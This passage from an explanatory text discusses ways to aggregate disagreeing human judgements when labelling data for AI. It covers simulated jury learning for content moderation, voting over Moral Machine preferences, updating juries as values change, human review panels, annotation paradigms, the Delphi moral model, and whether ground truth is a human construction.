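3. Draw 100 juries at random from the annotators who fit the description.
4. Predict every juror's rating and take each jury's average, or its majority vote if the labels are yes or no.
5. Use the result of the median jury as the verdict.

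The operator also sees how many of the 100 juries reached each verdict, which shows how much depends on the draw.

Suppose that in a large dataset, as in the ten-annotator example, one in seven members of group A and every member of group B would call a comment offensive. Suppose also that a jury needs at least seven votes to call the comment offensive.

| Seats for group B | Juries that call the comment offensive |
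|---|---|
| 3 | 3% |
| 4 | 9% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 6 | 60% |
| 7 | 100% |

Group B makes up 30% of the original panel, or three or four seats on the jury, and a jury with that many Group B members leaves the comment up. An operator who gives the two groups equal numbers of seats gets the opposite verdict from the same predictions. Gordon and colleagues' program can search for the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its verdict. It can also allocate seats by topic, for instance by adding women when a comment is about women.

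They trained the model on the toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected on a scale from 0 to 4. On new comments, its average error for individual ratings was 0.61, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that makes one prediction per comment. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given people's groups but not their identities had an overall error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modelling individuals. The difficulty of predicting new people matters less here, because every juror comes from the dataset. It remains uncertain whether these jurors judge as the forum's own members would.

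Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design a jury for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the juries. In the original dataset, an average of 74% of each comment's annotators were white. Non-white members held about three-quarters of the seats on the moderators' juries, 2.9 times their share in the dataset. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted.

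These juries reversed an average of 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions. Two annotators disagreed about the comments affected 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

The choice of jurors probably doesn't account for all of the 13.6% of decisions that changed, because the juries and the classifier also used different models. On 550 comments with ten ratings each, jury learning predicted the average rating with an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the classifier. Both were predicting the average of the same ten people's ratings, so some decisions would have changed even with a jury that matched the dataset's annotators. Testing such a jury would separate the effect of the jurors from the effect of the model.

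Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who selects racist jurors will get a racist model. They also worry that platforms could use simulated juries to avoid blame for their own decisions. They recommend that platforms publish each jury's make-up so that people can challenge it. The comparison with a courtroom is loose, because real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another, whereas the program only combines predictions of what each person would have said alone.

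### Giving everyone a vote

A developer can try to include everyone's judgement instead of choosing a jury. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) did this in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, using data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The data contain about 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million people, or 14 each on average.

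The method describes each possible outcome by features such as the number of victims and their ages. It then learns how much weight each person puts on each feature. If μ_a and μ_b are the resulting average values of two outcomes for one person, the probability that this person prefers a is:

P(a beats b) = Φ(μ_a − μ_b)

Φ is the normal distribution function from the earlier discussion of distributional rewards. The next step combines all the personal models into a single summary model. When the car faces a dilemma, the program uses the summary model to predict how voters would rank the available outcomes and applies a voting rule to those rankings. Noothigattu and colleagues intend this only for cases where the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

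They proved that with a summary of this form, most common voting rules accept the same winner, the outcome with the highest average value. The theorem applies to the summary and doesn't show that the voters' own rankings would give the same result under every rule. In the earlier example with three chatbot answers, the Borda count chose B and the Copeland rule chose A. No summary of this form can reproduce that population's rankings, because the two rules would then have to agree. Combining the personal models therefore settles the conflict between A and B before any voting takes place.

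Critics also object to the use of the data. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that Edmond Awad, one of the experiment's creators, said its original purpose was only to describe people's judgements, yet he also co-wrote the proposal to automate decisions with its data. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that aggregating preferences doesn't make a decision ethical. If the designers leave out race and ethnicity, for example, they make an ethical choice that didn't come from the votes, and the resulting model no longer describes everything the voters care about.

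Noothigattu and colleagues reply that philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without agreeing, while a car in a crash has to act. That is a good reason to have some procedure for choosing what the car does, but it doesn't show that the votes should come from people who happened to visit a website.

### Replacing the jury as values change

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) combines juries with voting and adds a way to update them. Freedman argues that if researchers had built a widely used AI system in 1956 around the values of the time, people would now find it repressive, and its continued use would hold back moral change.

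The method starts with personal reward models like those in LoRe, but allows a person's weights on the shared reward functions to be negative, to represent dislikes. A language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. To update the jury later, the developer asks new people a few of the original questions and learns only their weights. The shared functions stay the same, so updating takes little data and computation.

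Since no one has data from future populations, Freedman simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each simulated person had weights for six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Juries of 30 used four voting rules to choose between answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft.

Juries drawn from a single century chose the same answer under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases. A jury drawn evenly from all three centuries did so on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, this mixed jury chose the 16th-century jury's favourite under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, and under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the least popular answers one by one. It chose the 20th-century jury's favourite under the Borda count and the Copeland rule. The 16th-century jurors were much more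 alike than those from the other centuries, so their first choices were probably more concentrated. The voting rule mattered most when jurors had different values, which is also when a developer most needs the rule to be fair.

The experiment illustrates the procedure but is not evidence about history, because Freedman set each century's values by hand. It also can't show how large a real change in values the system could follow.

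A theorem gives a limit on how far the jury's values can lag behind the population's. If the jury consists of people recruited in the last ω rounds, and the population's values move by at most δ per round, then:

distance from the population ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2

The first error comes from learning jurors' weights imperfectly, and the second from having a limited number of jurors. The last term measures how outdated the jury is. With δ = 0.02, this term is 0.04 for a jury recruited over five rounds and 0.10 for one recruited over eleven. Recruiting over more rounds adds jurors but makes the jury more outdated.

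The limit covers only values that the original shared functions can express. If people began to care about something that none of these functions captures, new weights couldn't represent the change, and the formula wouldn't count it as an error. The jury can also choose only from the answers that the language model has written.

### Sending disputed cases to people

A forum can let software handle the easy cases and ask people to decide the disputed ones. Koshy and colleagues built Venire, the Reddit system described earlier, to do this. They cite an audit in which pairs of moderators disagreed about 23% of comments, but most of the moderators they interviewed thought disagreements were rare in their own teams. One admitted that moderators seldom learn of each other's decisions.

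Koshy and colleagues got the best results by calling a panel when the first moderator's decision differed from the predicted majority. Calling one for the cases with the closest predicted split was a poor way to make decisions more consistent, because a panel helps little when moderators are almost evenly divided. If 55% of moderators would remove a comment, one random moderator agrees with the majority 55% of the time, and a panel of three does so about 57% of the time. If 80% would remove it, a panel raises the figure from 80% to 90%.

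Consistency here means agreement with the majority of a larger group. A forum that wants to hear dissent might call panels on close cases even if they rarely make the outcome more consistent. Several moderators expected these panel discussions to lead to clearer rules.

In a trial with six moderators, the predictions had more influence on when the moderators called a panel than on how they voted. The main drawback is time. One moderator in the earlier interviews said that a decision that takes three days may come too late to matter, and another thought that consensus often wasn't worth the effort for volunteers.

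*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) lets moderators decide how much predicted disagreement should trigger a review. Its model predicts both whether a comment is toxic and how much annotators would disagree about it. It also uses conformal prediction, which turns a single estimate into a range designed to contain the true value with a chosen frequency. In a simple version, if 90% of the model's errors on held-out comments are smaller than 0.15, the range is the estimate plus or minus 0.15. A wide range means the estimate is uncertain, while a high estimate of disagreement with a narrow range indicates that people are likely to disagree.

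Review panels do not settle whose judgement counts, because someone has to choose the panel. For example, a team of moderators may vote carefully on a comment about a group that none of them belongs to.

### Whether several answers can be right

These procedures produce a decision, but they don't show that it is correct or that the dissenters were wrong. The amount of disagreement doesn't show this either, because people can disagree about a sum that has one answer, and a hundred people can agree on a mistake. The ten annotators' votes on the comment can be understood in three ways.

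| Reading | What an "offensive" label states | How a sincere annotator can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One truth, imperfectly known | The comment is offensive | By misjudging the comment |
| A report of opinion | This annotator finds the comment offensive | By pressing the wrong button or misdescribing their own view |
| Truth relative to a standpoint | The comment is offensive by a certain standard | By misapplying that standard |

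The single-truth reading is most convincing when evidence other than the annotators' opinions can settle the question. If radiologists disagree about whether a scan shows cancer, a tissue sample may reveal who was right. *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a widely used dataset that labels mushrooms "edible" or "poisonous". The labels came from a field guide, and mushrooms of unknown edibility went into the "poisonous" class as a precaution, but whether those mushrooms are safe to eat doesn't depend on their label.

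The same reading is defensible for moral questions. People who disagree about them give reasons, change their minds and come to see some past practices as mistakes. Noothigattu and colleagues quote an argument by Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's moral views could cancel out individual moral mistakes, which makes sense only if moral views can be mistaken. Freedman's example of 1956 is also more troubling on this reading, because a system with the values of that time would be wrong and not merely out of date. In practice, though, offensiveness has no equivalent of a tissue sample, so even if one side is mistaken, a developer may have no independent way to find out which.

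Film ratings, like those in the Netflix Prize, fit the second reading much better, because each rating is a fact about the person who gave it. The same can be true of the answers ten people give to the question "Do you find this comment offensive?" If four say yes, a model can be correct about the panel by predicting 40%, or about Ana by predicting her answer. On this reading, researchers need no theory of what offensiveness really is, and they can test predictions by asking people.

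However, the forum can't decide what to do from a report of opinion alone. If 40% of people object to a comment, the forum still needs a rule such as "remove comments to which more than 30% object", and that rule is not a report of anyone's reaction. The reading also misrepresents some annotators. A person who calls a comment racist usually means to describe the comment, and wouldn't accept that someone who denies it is equally right.

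On the third reading, a label can be correct by one standard and incorrect by another. The forum r/ChangeMyView bans rudeness and hostility towards other users. A remark may break that rule and still be acceptable banter on another forum, so moderators of the two forums can label it differently and both be right. A new moderator who misunderstands the rule is still wrong. The main advantage of this reading over treating labels as reports of opinion is that it allows several correct answers without making every sincere answer correct.

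Defenders of a single truth can reply that the two moderators are answering different questions. Once the question specifies the forum and its rule, it may have only one correct answer, which everyone can accept. To disagree, a relativist has to claim that some questions, such as whether the forum's rule is a good one, have no single answer even when everything relevant is specified. But then the relativist can't say that a prejudiced community's standard is mistaken, only that it is wrong by other standards.

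A team can apply different readings to different labels. Whether a message contains someone's home address is a matter of fact. Only the recipient can report whether it upset them, and whether it counts as harassment may depend on the platform's rules.

### Asking for opinions or applying a rule

The instructions can make clear which kind of question annotators are answering. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. Descriptive annotation encourages annotators to give their own views, so the dataset works like a detailed survey. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply one view set out in the guidelines, so that a model can learn to apply it to new examples.

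If the question was whether people found the comment offensive, the six-to-four split is itself the result. If the question was whether the comment broke a particular rule, the split suggests that the rule is unclear or that some annotators misapplied it. Röttger and colleagues recommend that dataset builders choose one approach deliberately and document the choice.

*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives content moderation as an example of a task that suits prescriptive annotation. Users can read a rule and appeal if a moderator misapplies it, which they can't easily do with an average of strangers' reactions. But the people who write the rule then decide whose judgement counts. They could base the rule on a survey of users, in which case a descriptive dataset would help them write the guidelines for a prescriptive one.

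*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that prescriptive datasets usually don't record which guideline led to each label, and proposes recording the guideline with the label. A team could then tell whether two annotators read the same guideline differently or relied on different ones.

Labels collected for one purpose can mislead when a team uses them for another. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, by Fleisig and colleagues, describes an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues on judgements such as whether an outfit breaks a dress code. Annotators were less willing to say that something broke a rule than to say that it had the features the rule prohibits. A forum that trains a model on descriptions such as "contains an insult", and then removes every comment the model gives that label, may therefore enforce its rule more strictly than the annotators would.

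Many tasks combine the two approaches, with guidelines that exclude some answers and leave annotators free to choose among the rest. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which annotators can reasonably label "painting" or "bird", but not "cat".

### Delphi and the single moral verdict

Delphi, the system introduced in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), shows how a description of people's moral judgements can become a verdict on what is right. Its creators trained a language model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which they compiled from existing datasets of such judgements. They then published a demonstration in which the model responded to a described action with a single moral judgement.

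Delphi's creators described it as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it predicted what people judge to be right or wrong, whether or not those judgements are correct. On this view, an immoral answer reflects people's judgements rather than a fault in the model.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) rejects this defence. It argues that even if the judgements in the Norm Bank were diverse and representative, they would at most make the data useful for describing morality, and that a model that issues moral judgements unavoidably creates and reinforces norms. It also notes that the creators' list of stages for a machine ethics system ends with "Judge". One of the paper's examples is a question on which the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists has published a recommendation, so a moral verdict could also work as medical advice.

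The critics are right about the form of the output. Someone can check the statement "Most of the annotators judged this to be wrong", but "It's wrong" leaves out the annotators and the size of the majority. The training data fit the second reading of disagreement, while the answer sounds like a claim about a single truth. Predicting the distribution of judgements and naming the population would remove much of the confusion. Some influence on norms would remain, since published opinion polls can also affect what people think is acceptable.

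### Objections to keeping every perspective

A team that keeps every judgement also keeps the prejudiced ones. An annotator who sees nothing wrong with a racial slur may have a consistent point of view, and a model can learn it like any other. Fleisig and colleagues observe that researchers who collect differing judgements rarely state which disagreements they consider acceptable. They warn that without a stated limit, the limit will depend on the annotators' combined opinions and will be hard to identify or challenge.

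Perspectivists can reply that a majority vote also counts prejudiced annotators but hides what they contributed. Recording individual labels lets a team find prejudiced judgements and decide how to treat them. The team can also keep a judgement in the data without giving it any weight in a decision. These are good reasons to keep individual labels, but a team that gives some judgements no weight needs a reason that doesn't come from the votes. If the reason is that those judgements are mistaken, the team has accepted that not every perspective on the question is correct.

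Another objection is that counting people equally ignores differences in knowledge. A soft label from a hundred random people is a poor guide to a medical scan. Fleisig and colleagues propose a spectrum from "democratic" tasks, such as setting a community's norms, to "expert-driven" ones, such as medical diagnosis. They treat lived experience as a form of expertise, so the people a slur targets may count as experts on it.

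This answers the objection, but the earlier case for asking the people a comment targets rests on two reasons: what they know and what they have at stake. Their knowledge supports giving their judgements more weight as evidence. Their stake gives them a claim to be heard even if they know no more than anyone else, just as tenants should have a say about their building even if they aren't architects.

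Using demographic groups to represent perspectives, as in a jury with six seats for women, can also suggest that each group shares a perspective, although demographics predict individual judgements poorly. The moderators in the jury learning study could allocate seats only by race, gender and political affiliation, so they couldn't reserve seats for people who had experienced online harassment. Preference models with group guarantees have the same problem, because a developer has to name the groups first.

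Gordon and colleagues reply that jury learning models individuals and shows the operator how much the members of a group differ. Fleisig and colleagues recommend asking annotators about whatever is likely to cause disagreement on the particular task. They also think it matters that people from different backgrounds are heard even if they often agree. This argument is about fairness, so the weak predictive power of demographics doesn't refute it. However, recruiting more people from minority groups has drawbacks for them, including extra work and a loss of privacy.

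Fleisig and colleagues argue that personal predictions don't remove these problems, because someone still has to decide when personalisation is appropriate. A better range of options sometimes helps. If one person wants a chatbot's answer to be free of discrimination and another wants it to be short, a single answer can satisfy both. A forum might hide a disputed comment behind a warning instead of deleting it.

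They also cite critics who argue that better representation can distract from larger questions. Collecting a more diverse set of faces may make a facial recognition system more accurate, but it doesn't address whether anyone should use the system for surveillance. Annotators usually have no say in that decision.

### Choices behind every ground truth

Högberg and colleagues argue that these choices arise in all tasks, not only subjective ones, because people construct every ground truth. Someone decides what to observe, which instruments and categories to use, and who assigns the labels. Different decisions would produce different labels for the same task.

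One of their examples is a program that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and was right 74% of the time. After researchers merged the types into five broader classes, a newly trained version was right 92% of the time. The higher score doesn't make five classes the better ground truth. Mission planners choosing a landing site have to decide whether they need the finer distinctions and how many errors they can accept.

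In another example, a catalogue of new craters on Mars counted a crater as "fresh" only if earlier images showed the same place without it. Högberg and colleagues note that some fresh craters were therefore probably labelled "not fresh". A crater's age doesn't depend on which images are available, so people constructed the label but not the fact it was supposed to record. This example fits the view that there is one truth which people know imperfectly, whereas the Mars terrain example fits the view that correctness depends on a purpose. Both support the claim that ground truths depend on human choices, but not Högberg and colleagues' broader claim that all truths are constructed.

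They reject the argument that experts can supply neutral labels, because experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgements. They also doubt that more data would solve the problem, since someone would still have to choose what to collect. They recommend that researchers document their choices, build several ground truths for the same task and compare how models perform on each. They call this standard "situated reliability", meaning that a model is reliable for a particular use and not in general.

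A forum could test its filter separately against labels from its moderators, a sample of its members and the people whom the comments target. Collecting three sets of labels would cost more than collecting one. If the filter did well on the moderators' labels but badly on the targets', the forum would have to say which group's labels it had chosen to follow, and the people affected could dispute that choice.
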